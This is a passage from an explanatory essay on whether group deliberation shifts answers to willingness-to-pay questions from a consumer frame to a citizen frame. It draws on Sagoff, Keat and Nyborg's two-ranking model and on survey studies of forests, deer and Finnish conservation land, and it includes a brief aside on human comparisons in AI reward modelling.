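# Citizen and consumer answers: does group deliberation change what a preference question measures?

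## Two ways to answer the same question

Governments have to decide how much to spend on things that nobody buys in a shop, such as clean rivers, nature reserves and quiet streets. One way to learn what these are worth to people is to ask them. People can answer as consumers, by considering what they want for themselves, or as citizens, by considering what is right for everyone. Researchers sometimes let people discuss the question in a group before they answer, and they disagree about what the discussion does. It may help people give a more settled answer to the question they had in mind all along, or it may move them from the consumer's role to the citizen's, in which case their later answer measures something else.

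An invented town of 10,000 households has a river running through it. The old treatment works is failing, and the council asks one family how much yearly tax they would pay to keep the water clean. The family walks along the bank on summer Sundays but doesn't swim or fish. They settle on 20 euros a year, based on those walks. At 25 they would rather keep the money and walk somewhere else.

Then the council asks what yearly tax per household would be right for the town. The family now thinks of the anglers, the children who swim below the weir, and neighbours who would struggle to pay another bill. They answer 60 euros, the highest tax at which they would still vote for the scheme.

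Their two answers are consistent, because the 20 euros is what the clean river adds to their own life and the 60 euros is their view of what the town should do. Similarly, a childless couple can get nothing out of a new school and still vote to build it. The answer for the town can also be the smaller one. A keen angler might pay 90 euros a year for his own fishing but think the council should charge at most 40, because the pensioners next door have to pay it too.

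The philosopher Russell Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, also used a polluted river to separate two judgments: what the unpolluted water contributes to a person's own well-being, and what value it has over and above that, for other people or in itself. The role in which a person answers by asking what an option does for their own life is the consumer frame. The role in which a person answers by asking which option is right or best for the whole community is the citizen frame. (Mark Sagoff, the philosopher whose book Keat was discussing, went further and held that a citizen's answer is not a preference at all.)

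An unframed question, such as "Would you pay 40 euros a year to keep the river clean?", leaves the choice of role to the respondent, so the family could honestly answer no for itself or yes for the town. Miller, Saunders and Tait (2016), in *Consumers or citizens*, point out that the economic theory behind such surveys assumes a consumer's answer, while respondents may in some settings be considering more than their own interests. Researchers can specify the role in the question. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä (2005), in *Consumer versus citizen preferences in contingent valuation*, did this in a Finnish survey about a yearly tax to preserve conservation areas. They told some respondents to weigh the options "solely from the point of view of your own welfare" and asked whether they would personally be willing to pay. They told others to answer as citizens, considering both their own welfare and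 the whole society's, and asked whether they would vote for preservation if it cost them the same tax. In their judgment, a survey yields ambiguous results if it doesn't specify which type of answer respondents should give.

### Putting a sum on the river

Economists express the value of the river as willingness to pay, the most a person would give up in money to obtain or keep something. The formal definition in Bishop and Boyle (2018), *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, is the payment that leaves a person exactly indifferent:

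v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP)

Here v is the level of well-being a person can reach, P is prices, y is income, Q₀ is the dirty river and Q₁ is the clean one. If the family has 30,000 euros a year, a willingness to pay of 20 euros means it is exactly as well off with the dirty river and 30,000 euros as with the clean river and 29,980.

The 60 euros does not fit this equation. If the council charged that much, the family would be paying for something worth 20 in its own life and would be worse off by the equivalent of 40 euros a year, yet it would still vote for the tax. An economist can account for part of the difference within the equation by letting v depend on the neighbours' welfare as well. Preferences that include other people's welfare are called altruistic, and they blur the line between the frames without obviously removing it.

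Researchers commonly use two survey methods to estimate willingness to pay for things that have no market price. In contingent valuation, they describe a single change, such as how the new works would alter the river, and ask people what they would pay for it. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) describes a common version in which people say whether they would vote for the change at a stated cost. Researchers give different households different costs and estimate the average willingness to pay from how the share of yes answers falls as the cost rises.

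In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features and in cost. One card might offer a swimming ban with no tax, no ban for a tax of 15 euros, or no ban and replanted banks for 25 euros. MARBEFES (2026), a guide to these surveys, contrasts this method, which treats the good as a bundle of attributes, with contingent valuation, which treats it as a whole. Researchers use many such choices to estimate how much each feature adds to an option's appeal and how much each euro of tax takes away. If lifting the swimming ban adds 0.6 points of appeal and each euro removes 0.03, then lifting the ban is worth 0.6 divided by 0.03, or 20 euros.

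Neither method by itself determines whether people answer as consumers or as citizens. A respondent can tick the 25-euro card because she likes willows or because she thinks the town needs them.

Governments use these sums in public decisions. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency measures the gains and losses from a regulation by what individuals would pay or would need in compensation (EPA 2024). The UK Treasury is more wary of asking people for such sums. *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public proposals, warns that survey answers are often "biased or inconsistent" and tells officials to use them only where they lack robust evidence from how people behave, such as the prices they pay for houses near green space.

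### Asking after discussion

Deliberation here means that people receive information and exchange reasons in a structured group discussion before they give their answers. Its best-known format is the citizens' jury, which Bunse, Rendon and Luque (2015) describe in *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services?* Organisers recruit 12 to 16 people who broadly resemble their community. Over a few days the jurors hear and question witnesses, argue, and recommend a course of action. They need not be unanimous, and their recommendation is advisory.

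Kenyon and Hanley, in *Economic and Participatory Approaches to Environmental Evaluation*, ran a slightly smaller jury on a plan to restore floodplain forest in the Ettrick Valley in southern Scotland. Eleven jurors met for three days and an evening and heard ten witnesses, who each spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, followed by 30 to 40 minutes of discussion. The organisers asked the jurors what such projects should aim to achieve and how to tell whether they had succeeded. They did not ask the jury to give the forest a monetary value.

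To obtain a monetary value, the same researchers designed a valuation workshop. Each participant first filled in a contingent valuation questionnaire alone. Groups of four to seven people then listed and ranked the project's good points and its problems, suggested remedies, and discussed how to judge its success. At the end each participant, alone again, said whether they would change their original sum, and why. Comparing the two answers shows whether participants changed their valuations after the discussion, a comparison that isn't possible when a jury reports only its recommendation.

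Researchers call this family of methods deliberative monetary valuation, and its formats ask different questions. In a market stall, five to twelve people attend two meetings, keep a diary of their thoughts in between, and at the end write down their own willingness to pay in confidence. In a value jury, the jurors are asked from the start to look for a value that best reflects the interests of society at large. Because a value jury combines discussion with a citizen's question, a researcher who finds unusual answers there cannot tell from those answers alone whether the discussion or the question produced them.

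### Reliability and validity

The Treasury's two complaints, "biased" and "inconsistent", refer to different faults. Bishop and Boyle explain the difference with an archer, who is reliable if her arrows land close together and valid if they centre on the bull's eye. A survey is reliable if people give the same answer when asked again in the same circumstances, and valid if the answers measure what the researcher intended.

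A question's construct is the underlying thing it is meant to measure, which researchers cannot observe directly. Intelligence, which an IQ test is meant to measure, is a familiar example. Willingness to pay is another, because researchers cannot see the sum at which a household becomes indifferent between paying for something and going without it.

To check reliability, researchers often give the same people the same survey twice. The check works only if nothing relevant changed in between. If too little time has passed, people may just repeat what they remember saying, which is a risk whenever both answers come from a single meeting. Validity is harder to check because there is no true figure to compare the answers with. Researchers look for indirect evidence, such as whether two methods of estimating the same value agree, though they can agree because both are wrong in the same direction.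 In its chapter on contingent valuation, the OECD calls the method's validity the central debate.

A measure can become more reliable while moving away from what it was meant to measure. Suppose five households value the river's benefit to their own lives at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 euros. The average is 20, and the standard error, which estimates how much the average would vary between samples, is about 7. After a day of discussion, the same households answer 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The average is now 60 and the standard error about 3.5, so by this gauge the survey has become twice as precise. But if the council wanted to know what the river does for each household's own life, and the households have begun to answer for the town, the new average is 40 euros too high.

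Group deliberation may narrow the spread of answers by moving people from the consumer question to the citizen question, without making anyone surer of their answer. Consumer sums differ because households differ. One family fishes every weekend and another never goes near the water, so the spread is real information rather than noise. Citizen answers all concern the same town, so they may vary less, though citizens also disagree, sometimes bitterly, and the spread can grow instead. A narrower spread is therefore no evidence of which question people were answering.

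### Two readings of a changed answer

Suppose, then, that the family goes to a valuation workshop, writes 20 euros beforehand and 60 afterwards.

One explanation is stabilisation, the claim that deliberation measures the same construct with less noise, such as haste and ignorance. At the workshop an engineer explains that without the new works the river will stink by June and the council will close the path. The family had pictured slightly cloudier water. They now see that they would lose their Sundays by the river altogether, and they would pay 60 to prevent that. They answered the same question both times but understood it properly only the second time.

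The rival explanation, role shift, is that deliberation moves people from answering as consumers to answering as citizens, and so changes what the question measures. On this account, the family learned nothing new about its walks, which are still worth 20 euros to it. It began to ask what the town ought to do because it sat beside a woman whose children swim below the weir and had to offer reasons that would persuade strangers.

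Both explanations end with an answer of 60, so we can't tell from the sums alone which is right, and both can be true of the same person. Advocates of deliberation have often wanted both effects. Kenyon and Hanley list as advantages of juries that jurors get information and time that survey respondents lack, and that they can consider what is best for society, which some critics of surveys regard as the right question. If jurors only become better informed, their answers correct the survey's, but if they also start answering a different question, the survey's answers were not mistaken.

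Lo and Spash (2013), in *Deliberative monetary valuation*, found a similar split among researchers. The approach they call preference economisation focuses on respondents' poor understanding of the issue, while preference moralisation appeals to community values and favours arguments made in the public interest. These labels describe researchers' aims and are not evidence of what participants do. On the moralising side, Spash (2007), in *Deliberative monetary valuation (DMV)*, had already raised the prospect of a "transformative and moralising experience" in small groups. *Deliberative Valuation*, a guidance page from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, recommends the method partly because it encourages people to look beyond self-interest.

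Which explanation is right can determine whether the scheme passes a cost-benefit test. Suppose the new works cost 400,000 euros a year, or 40 per household, and the family is typical of the town. At 20 euros each, the 10,000 households value the clean river at 200,000 and the scheme fails. At 60 each, they value it at 600,000 and it passes. If discussion merely stabilised the answers, the council should discard the old total and build. If it changed the role in which people answered, the river is still worth 200,000 to the households in their own lives, and the 600,000 may count the swimmers' benefit twice, once in the swimmers' own sums and again in their neighbours'. The later answers would still be useful to the council as evidence that households would vote for a 40-euro tax that leaves most of them slightly worse off as consumers.

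The choice also affects how to spend a research budget, because workshops are slow and small. If they only reduce noise, a larger ordinary survey can partly replace them, since a bigger sample shrinks the standard error, though it cannot correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares. If workshops lead people to answer as citizens instead of consumers, averaging more consumer answers will not produce a citizen answer, and a council that wants both has to collect and report them separately.

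Developers of AI systems face the same problem when they train a system on human comparisons. People pick the better of two outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those picks and use it to score new outputs. A person comparing two answers can choose the one they would like to receive or the one it would be best for everyone to receive, and the training reflects whichever role they took.

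## Why a citizen answer might be a different kind of thing

The dispute over what discussion does matters most if consumers and citizens give different kinds of answer. Mark Sagoff thought they do, and in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), whose argument Keat sets out in detail, he distinguished wants from judgments. A man who says he wants a boat is reporting a fact about himself. He doesn't have to justify it, and a neighbour who would rather have a greenhouse isn't contradicting him. If he says that the town ought to clean its river, he is stating an opinion about what is right. He may be mistaken, other people can ask for his reasons, and a neighbour who says the town ought to leave the river alone is contradicting him.

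Economists usually treat both statements as wants. Norton (1994), in *Economists' Preferences and the Preferences of Economists*, traces this to the principle of consumer sovereignty, under which an economist takes people's preferences as given and doesn't ask whether they are wise. The principle is convenient because an economist can express any preference as the sum a person would give up for it, then add that sum to other people's. Norton gives the example of people who believe that a wild species has value in its own right. Economists ask what these people would pay to protect the species and record the sum as its "existence value", without claiming to capture the moral content of the belief.

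Sagoff called this a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as a kind of thing it is not. One of Sagoff's illustrations is a criminal trial in which the court asks the jurors, before they hear any evidence, which verdict they would prefer, and then calculates which verdict has the greater net benefit. Suppose nine jurors would each pay 10 euros to see the defendant convicted and three would each pay 50 to see him go free. Acquittal wins by 150 euros to 90. The figures may accurately measure the jurors' preferences, but the trial is meant to determine whether the defendant is guilty. He thought it would be just as absurd to let parents' willingness to pay decide whether a school teaches creationism as science.

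Sagoff (1998) restated the view ten years later in *Aggregation and Deliberation in Valuing Environmental Public Goods*. He argues that people's judgments about policy express principled views of the public interest, and that researchers can take account of them only by moving towards a jury-like method, in which informed discussion leads towards a consensus. If he is right, a clearer questionnaire will not turn a judgment about the river into a better estimate of willingness to pay, because the respondent was judging the public interest rather than estimating what he himself would pay.

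Sagoff found support in how people react to valuation surveys, since many either refuse to name a sum or name an infinite one. He concluded that the question was absurd, whereas economists who favour the method tend to conclude that the questionnaire needs work or that respondents are being irrational or strategic.

### How far the mistake reaches

Keat shares Sagoff's dislike of settling environmental questions by cost-benefit analysis but applies the charge of category mistake more narrowly. In his river example, it is a category mistake to price the judgment that pollution is wrong, but not to price what clean water adds to someone's own life, though a person may refuse to price that too. Keat compares this second refusal to friendship. A person who won't name the price of a friend is saying that nothing on sale compares with what the friendship does for him, which is a statement about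 his own well-being. A researcher who counts every refusal as a citizen's answer will therefore misclassify some consumer answers.

Keat also thinks that Sagoff's account of debate is too thin to support the trial example. Sagoff held that citizens reason well when they show virtues such as tolerance and a willingness to listen, and that no method can settle their disagreements for them. Keat replies that deciding a trial by preference looks ludicrous because courts have rules about what counts as evidence of guilt, and these virtues can't replace those rules. He compares citizens with scientists, who have no formula for choosing between theories but agree that predictive power and simplicity count in a theory's favour.

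A judgment can be mistaken only if something could count against it. Some of the river family's beliefs as citizens clearly meet this condition, such as their estimate of how many neighbours would struggle with the bill. It is harder to say what would show that they had given the anglers too much weight relative to the pensioners.

Sagoff's best evidence that people are both consumers and citizens at once came from his students. He asked them about a ski resort that Disney planned to build in a near-wilderness part of Sequoia National Park. Many said enthusiastically that they would visit it, but almost all said no when he asked whether the government should allow it. Sagoff saw a conflict between what the students wanted for themselves and what they thought was right for the nation.

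Keat suggests changing the exercise so that Sagoff asks the students to consider everyone else who would enjoy the resort. They would then have to weigh wilderness against other people's holidays, and a citizen can care about both. Keat argues that Americans share a belief that a good society gives people plenty to consume, just as they share a love of wild places. A citizen who favours the resort for the sake of its future visitors is no more selfish than one who opposes it. Citizens might even decide, after a proper debate, that the government should settle such questions by adding up what people would pay. A researcher therefore can't identify a citizen's answer by how strongly it favours the environment.

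Keat also doubts that wants are plain facts about a person. Shoppers usually judge whether a purchase will do them good, and they can judge badly. Norton makes the same point with the drug addict and the common experience of wanting something very much and finding that it led to disaster. So the family could be wrong about its own life when it gives the 20 euros, just as it could be wrong about the town when it gives the 60.

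That difference gives at least a rough way to separate the two answers, which matters because Orr (2007), in *Values, preferences, and the citizen-consumer distinction in cost-benefit analysis*, objects that the philosophers who attack cost-benefit analysis have failed to provide criteria for distinguishing values from preferences. Orr also objects that they assume impartial people must state values, and overlook the fact that people sometimes express their values in money, as when they give 50 euros to flood victims. This doesn't prove that nobody could supply a criterion. But the rough one is hard to apply, because a researcher can't tell whether a mistake is about the family or the town without already knowing which the family had in mind, and a sum of money doesn't reveal that.

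### Two rankings in one person

In *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation* (1996), the economist Karine Nyborg draws a similar distinction without relying on Sagoff's theory of values. She builds it from two concepts that economists already use to assess public projects. A utility function ranks situations by how well they serve one consumer, while a social welfare function ranks them by how well they serve society, taking everybody's interests into account.

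Somebody has to decide how much each person's interests count in a social welfare function. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, under very general assumptions, no rule can combine individuals' rankings into a ranking for society. But one person can still form her own ranking for society. She can believe that her neighbour is much worse off and that his interests should count for more, whether or not anyone agrees. Economists often call such a person the planner or the ethical observer. Nyborg asks why only some people should fit this description. In a democracy anybody could win office, and it would be odd to claim that only officials can make moral judgments. Anyone may therefore have two rankings, one for personal interests and one for society.

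Nyborg takes this idea from the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote in 1955 that each individual has a social welfare function as well as a utility function. The social welfare function expresses what a person would prefer "on the basis of impersonal considerations alone". Harsanyi also argued that a rational person's impersonal ranking must follow the average of everyone's utility. Nyborg drops that requirement because she wants the model to fit people with many different ethical views.

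In her account, the ranking people use depends largely on the situation. A member of parliament who votes for her own private advantage will get into trouble, but nobody minds if she buys the cheese she likes on the way home. Voters fall in between, since there is no rule on whether to vote for themselves or for the country, though many people think they should do the latter. A respondent in a valuation survey has even less guidance. The researcher has set up an imaginary market, which suggests shopping, but the item for sale is a clean river and the question often resembles a ballot.

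The model itself has two steps. Imagine a person, j, in a community of n people. She begins by judging how well off each person i is. With the symbols used earlier for income and the river, and leaving out prices, which stay fixed, her judgment is

v_j(y_i, Q; a_i)

Here y_i is person i's income after tax, Q is the river's quality, which everyone shares, and a_i describes the person, for instance whether he fishes. When i is j herself, this function gives her personal ranking. For anyone else, it is her best attempt to see his interests as he sees them. Nyborg deliberately leaves out altruism and envy at this stage, so a neighbour's good luck makes nobody else better or worse off.

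Person j then combines these judgments into a social welfare function of her own:

W_j = W_j[v_j(y₁, Q; a₁), …, v_j(yₙ, Q; aₙ)]

W_j rises when anyone's well-being rises. How much it rises depends on person j's ethics, because she may think that an improvement for a poor household matters more than the same improvement for a rich one. The subscript j means that someone else could rank the same town's options differently. Nyborg leaves out views that don't concern human well-being, such as a belief in animal rights, to keep the mathematics simple, but a fuller version could include them.

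### Three respondents

Suppose a researcher now asks j what she would pay for a small improvement to the river. Nyborg describes three people who might answer. To shorten her formulas, let B_i be the well-being that person i would gain from the project, M_i the well-being he gets from one extra euro, and w_i the weight that j gives him, all as j judges them.

The economic man answers in the consumer frame. He would pay up to B_j / M_j, his own gain converted into euros.

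The political man with shared responsibility considers society's welfare and assumes that everyone will pay the same amount as he does. In Nyborg's words, he asks "What is the maximum amount I find it socially right for everybody to pay". He adds up everyone's weighted gains and divides by the weighted cost of taking one euro from each person:

Σ w_i B_i / Σ w_i M_i

The political man with sole responsibility also considers society's welfare but assumes that nobody else will pay. He is asking how much of his own income he would sacrifice if the project depended on him alone. The gains are the same as before, but the only cost is his own:

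Σ w_i B_i / w_j M_j

An invented village of 100 people shows how much these answers can differ. The council wants to restock the river with trout. Twenty villagers fish and would each gain 50 euros' worth of enjoyment, while the other 80 would gain nothing. For simplicity, the example assumes that a euro matters equally to everybody, however much they have already paid, and that citizens give everyone equal weight. The total gain is then 20 × 50 = 1,000 euros.

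| Respondent | Question in the respondent's mind | Angler's answer | Other villager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic man | What is it worth to me? | 50 | 0 |
| Political man, shared responsibility | What is the most that everyone should pay? | 10 | 10 |
| Political man, sole responsibility | What is the most I should give up if only I pay? | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If everyone pays 10 euros, the village spends 1,000 and gains 1,000, so a citizen who assumes equal payments will go no higher than 10. A citizen who thinks that she alone will pay can go up to 1,000, because until then the village gains more than she loses. When villagers switch from answering as consumers to answering as citizens who share responsibility, the angler's answer falls from 50 to 10 and his neighbour's rises from 0 to 10. Neither a rise nor a fall in someone's answer after a discussion therefore reliably shows that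 they have changed roles.

A citizen's answer depends on several things that don't affect a consumer's. If the respondent with shared responsibility thinks only ten villagers fish, he will say 5 euros. If he knows there are twenty but thinks only half the village will pay, he will say 20. If instead the anglers are rich and he gives them half the weight he gives other people, both when they gain and when they pay, he will say about 5.60. None of this would change the economic man's 50 or his neighbour's 0. Nyborg remarks that the citizen has to do "a whole little modelling exercise", often without essential facts. Researchers tend to design surveys for consumers, who don't need to know what other people will pay, so the questionnaire may not mention it.

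Some respondents do consider what other people will pay. Nyborg quotes from a study by Schkade and Payne (1993), who asked people what their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating waterfowl were dying. One person reasoned that if everybody had to pay, they could all manage at least 25 dollars. Another began by wondering how many millions of people would contribute. Overall, 41 per cent of the sample said that each household could give less if everyone did their part. These respondents offered 33 dollars on average, compared with 99 for the whole sample.

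Nyborg reads these people as citizens with shared responsibility, and the lower average fits her model, because the remaining respondents would include some who imagined paying alone. She acknowledges that they may have meant something slightly different, such as that most people should pay, or only those who care about birds. But someone who estimates what the nets cost and divides by the number of households may instead be looking for a fair price, without having any view of what the birds are worth to himself or to society.

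People who imagine paying alone can give enormous answers. Nyborg calculates that if each of Norway's 4.3 million inhabitants valued a change at a tenth of a cent a year, a citizen with sole responsibility would offer 4,300 dollars. Real people run out of money before that, or reach an income they feel they cannot go below. One respondent in the bird study, from a less privileged group, said that things were tight but still offered up to 1,000 dollars a year. Researchers often discard such answers as outliers.

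This limit on income could also explain why some people's answers hardly change with the size of the project. Suppose a villager can spare 600 euros a year and believes that she alone will pay. She will offer 600 whether the project is worth 1,000 or 5,000 to the village. In another survey about the oil ponds, which Nyborg cites, people did not offer significantly more on average to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Other economists have concluded from such results that people are buying a feeling of virtue. Nyborg's respondent might feel no such pleasure, and would be personally better off if she kept the money.

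Now suppose the council plans to drop the project and asks the same villager what compensation she would accept. Each additional euro benefits her less than the one before, while the loss falls on the whole village. If the village is large, there may be no payment to her alone that makes up for the loss. Someone who refuses any compensation may hold the river sacred, as Sagoff's argument would suggest, but someone who adds up everybody's well-being could refuse too. Nyborg doesn't claim that her model fully explains any of these patterns.

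### Altruism as a rival explanation

Many economists would say that altruistic preferences can explain the same answers without a second ranking. Blamey, Common and Quiggin had argued that people answering contingent valuation surveys may be expressing political judgments, so analysts can't safely use the results in a cost-benefit analysis. Rolfe and Bennett (1996) replied with the altruism argument in *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys*. They questioned whether altruistic or ethical motives are evidence of separate citizen values, and whether researchers could identify such values if they existed.

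In *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, Curtis and McConnell report the example of a parent buying a birthday present. The parent is not serving her own narrow interest, but the purchase can be explained without a theory of citizenship, because her child's happiness is one of the things she wants. Curtis and McConnell add that shoppers often let their ethics guide their purchases, for example by avoiding fur or clothes made with child labour. On this view, the river family has one ranking, which covers the neighbours as well as its own Sunday walks.

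Ovaskainen and Kniivilä write out the altruist's willingness to pay by adding other people's well-being, U, to the earlier equation:

v(Q₀, y, U₀) = v(Q₁, y − WTP, U₁)

U₀ is how well off the others are with the dirty river, and U₁ is how well off they are with the clean one. If the altruist expects the others to benefit, she will generally pay more than someone who cares only about herself.

Her answer also depends on what kind of altruist she is. Ovaskainen and Kniivilä distinguish altruists who care about others' overall well-being, including the tax they pay, from paternalistic altruists, who care only that others use the river. In the village, a paternalistic altruist might count every angler's 50 euros of enjoyment as if it were her own but ignore the anglers' tax bills. She would offer 1,000 euros even if everyone had to pay the same, because she counts only her own payment. An altruist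 who also counted everyone's tax would offer no more than 10 euros.

The table below shows the answers of altruists who care about other people's overall well-being. They count each euro that someone else gains or loses as a fraction of a euro of their own.

| Value placed on someone else's euro | Angler, if everyone pays | Other villager, if everyone pays | Angler, if paying alone | Other villager, if paying alone |
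|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 13.30 | 9.20 | 145 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row, when everybody pays the amount t, the angler gains 50 − t herself. The other 99 people together gain 950 − 99t, and she adds a tenth of that to her own gain. The total reaches zero when t is about 13.30. The bottom row matches Nyborg's two political men exactly. A researcher who receives an answer of 10 or 1,000 euros can't tell whether it came from a citizen or from a consumer who values her neighbours' gains as much as her own.

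Curtis and McConnell object that Nyborg's social welfare function can be made to behave exactly like an altruist's personal preferences. They also argue that nobody can test the citizen hypothesis, because neither behaviour nor survey answers conclusively reveal a person's motives. Their survey on deer control in Maryland found no difference in willingness to pay between people who appeared altruistic or public-spirited and everyone else, which they took as a reason not to worry about the distinction.

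Nyborg accepts that it may be difficult or even impossible to work out which ranking lies behind a choice. She keeps the distinction in *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus* (Nyborg, 2000), the journal version of her model, where people's social preferences can differ from their personal ones, because the two rankings concern different things. A parent who buys a present because she enjoys her child's pleasure is better off for it, while a citizen who votes for a tax because it is right may be worse off, like the river family at 60 euros. An analyst who adds up benefits is trying to total people's well-being, but a judgment about society's welfare already includes everyone's well-being.

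Other economists have replied that motives don't matter, since nobody studying the demand for cars asks whether the buyer wanted speed or prestige. Nyborg answers that motives hardly matter for predicting how many cars people will buy, but may matter a lot for working out what good the cars do.

### What could tell them apart

Whether evidence could separate the two explanations depends partly on what altruism means. Economists commonly define utility by choice, so whatever a person chooses gives her more utility. Under that definition nobody can vote for a tax that makes her worse off, because the vote shows that she prefers the result. The altruistic explanation is then true of every consistent voter, so no observation could disprove it, but it also implies nothing about her well-being. The two explanations compete only if altruism means that other people's good fortune makes the altruist's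 own life better.

One way to look for altruism in that sense is to compare people with different personal stakes. In the village, a citizen's answer is the same whether or not he fishes, while an altruist who counts other people's euros at a tenth of her own says 13.30 if she fishes and 9.20 if she doesn't. Most altruists presumably put themselves first to some degree, so their own stake should affect their answers. The comparison can't distinguish a perfectly impartial altruist from a citizen. It can also mistake a citizen for an altruist because, as Nyborg says, personal interests may shape a person's ethical beliefs. For example, an angler may sincerely judge that the village owes a great deal to its anglers.

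More directly, after the family has said that the town should charge 60 euros, a researcher could ask whether such a tax would leave the household better or worse off. An altruist who offers 60 as the most she would pay should say that she would be about as well off as before. A citizen could answer "worse off, but it's still right". Nyborg cautions that people aren't used to separating their personal motives from their social ones, and that someone who acts on her principles may be happier for it, so part of a citizen's judgment may also belong in her well-being.

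The most telling evidence would come from several choices by the same person. Nyborg points out that someone who switches between two rankings can make choices that no single ranking would allow, even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose the river family votes in a referendum for a clean river with a tax of 40 euros per household over a dirty river with no tax. In a setting more like a shop, it chooses the dirty river with no tax over the clean river with a tax of 30 euros. It would also rather pay 30 euros for the clean river than 40. These preferences form a cycle. An altruist with one fixed ranking wouldn't choose this way, however generous she was.

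The test works only if nothing changes except the setting. If the referendum taxes everybody and the shop charges only the family, the family has different options in each setting, and a single altruistic ranking could explain the switch. Telling people to think only of themselves also spoils the test, because an altruist who follows that instruction will leave out her altruism. Random mistakes can also produce a circle, so a researcher would want to see the family choose consistently within each setting and inconsistently between them.

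Even then, an economist could keep the single ranking by treating a river that people vote for and a river that people buy as two different goods. The family would have one willingness to pay when voting and another when buying, and a researcher would still have to say which one the survey was meant to measure.

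## What changes when only the wording changes

Before concluding that a workshop raised the river family's answer from 20 euros to 60, a researcher needs to know how much rewording the question alone would have changed that answer. Several surveys without group discussion are relevant here. In some, researchers told people which role to take. In others, they asked everybody the same question and tried to infer each person's role afterwards, which proved harder.

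### Guessing the role from other answers

The Resource Assessment Commission, which advised the Australian government on natural resources, surveyed the public about saving forests in the country's south-east. According to *Pricing the South-East Forests*, an online case study, the commission sent questionnaires to 5,000 people picked at random from the electoral roll and spread evenly across 33 electorates.

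In *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the article Rolfe and Bennett were replying to, Blamey, Common and Quiggin (1995) used this survey to test whether people had answered as consumers. If they had, their income and the price should best predict their answers. If they had answered as citizens, their political views should matter more, such as whether they put the environment ahead of the economy. According to Curtis and McConnell, political views explained the yes and no answers better than the standard economic variables did. Blamey, Common and Quiggin concluded that the respondents were acting primarily as citizens.

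Political views also go along with personal tastes, which weakens this test. A woman who wants the government to protect forests probably likes walking in them, so her views would predict her answer even if she thought only of her own enjoyment. The price doesn't separate the citizen and consumer roles either, because a citizen who votes for a tax still has to pay it. The river family stopped at 60 euros partly because of what the bill would do to its neighbours.

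Blamey, Common and Quiggin warn against putting the answers people give as citizens into a cost-benefit analysis, and Ovaskainen and Kniivilä explain why. If a respondent counts only what the forest does for her, an analyst can add her sum to other people's. If she also counts other people's benefits, the total may include the same benefit twice. She may also count other people's costs. Suppose the forest is worth 90 euros to her, but she offers only 60 because she worries about the sawmill workers. An analyst who adds up such answers and then subtracts the sawmill's losses counts those losses twice. Researchers would have to extract the consumer's part of each answer before using it in a cost-benefit analysis, though the whole answer may be what they need to predict a referendum.

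The commission worried that respondents would promise money for the forests without considering other environmental problems they might have to pay for. It added some statements about those problems and expected the sums to fall, but *Valuing the Environment*, from the same online material, reports that people offered more. When the researchers asked why, test respondents said they hadn't realised things were so bad. The added statements hadn't mentioned citizens or consumers, so a change in the sums after a change in wording isn't by itself a sign that people changed roles.

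### Thirty-six people and some deer

Curtis and McConnell looked for citizen answers differently, by asking the same people about the same thing twice. Their telephone survey covered Maryland, where the number of deer had doubled in ten years to about 300,000. Interviewers explained that deer were now easier to see but also damaged crops, gardens and cars and spread Lyme disease, then asked whether people would like the population to continue to increase. The analysis covers the 512 people who said no.

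These people then heard a proposal to cut the deer in their county by 10 per cent over five years, using either sharpshooters or birth control. It would cost their household between 15 and 125 dollars in extra state income tax for one year. The interviewer asked them to vote for or against it, and only after they had voted asked whether, considering only themselves and not their friends or others, they would prefer more deer.

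Thirty-six people, or 7 per cent, now said yes. Curtis and McConnell treated them as the respondents with altruistic or citizen motives, because they had opposed more deer in general but wanted more for themselves. On average, these 36 would pay 90.6 dollars for deer control and the other 476 would pay 98.3. The difference was not statistically significant, so Curtis and McConnell concluded that the distinction between citizen and consumer motives hardly mattered in this case.

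Thirty-six people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 90 per cent confidence interval around their average, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 70 to 117 dollars, compared with 93 to 105 for the other 476. The published model estimates that belonging to the small group lowers willingness to pay by about 5 dollars, with a standard error of about 13. The true difference could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 31 dollars less to 20 dollars more, so failing to find a difference in these data doesn't rule out a gap of nearly a third.

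The sorting is doubtful too. A woman who opposes more deer because they eat her roses and because they cause her neighbours' car accidents gives the same answer both times, so she is counted among the 476 however public-spirited she is. Curtis and McConnell acknowledge that their questions identify only people whose concern for others changes the direction of their answer. In the other group, some of the 36 may have misheard, or changed their minds after hearing about the sharpshooters. The researchers found no correlation between the unexplained part of people's votes and the unexplained part of their later answers about themselves. They took this as reassurance that people had answered the later question from private interest alone, but random slips would produce no correlation either.

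Suppose, though, that the 36 did understand. They said that they personally would rather have more deer, so if they had considered only their own interests, they should have been willing to pay nothing to have fewer. Yet they were willing to pay about 90 dollars. If anything, this suggests that the role made a very large difference to them, which didn't show up because their public-minded answers were compared with other people's answers instead of with their own private ones.

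Curtis and McConnell tested whether people whose answers to another question marked them as public-minded would pay a different amount. They thought it impossible to test whether anybody was a citizen, because motives stay hidden. That argument has force against any attempt to infer motives from a sum of money. It has much less force against an experiment that randomly assigns the wording, because the researcher knows which wording each person heard and can measure its effect on the answers, whatever people's motives were.

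### Telling people which role to take

Ovaskainen and Kniivilä ran an experiment of this kind by post. The municipality of Ilomantsi in eastern Finland has about 20,000 hectares of strictly protected forest and peatland, including two national parks, and local people had argued in public about whether that land should be protected. In October 2000 the researchers mailed a questionnaire to 2,400 residents of the surrounding province. It described one future in which protection continued and taxes rose, and another in which the land was used for timber and possibly peat or tourism. Each person was shown one of six yearly tax amounts, between about 8 and 151 euros.

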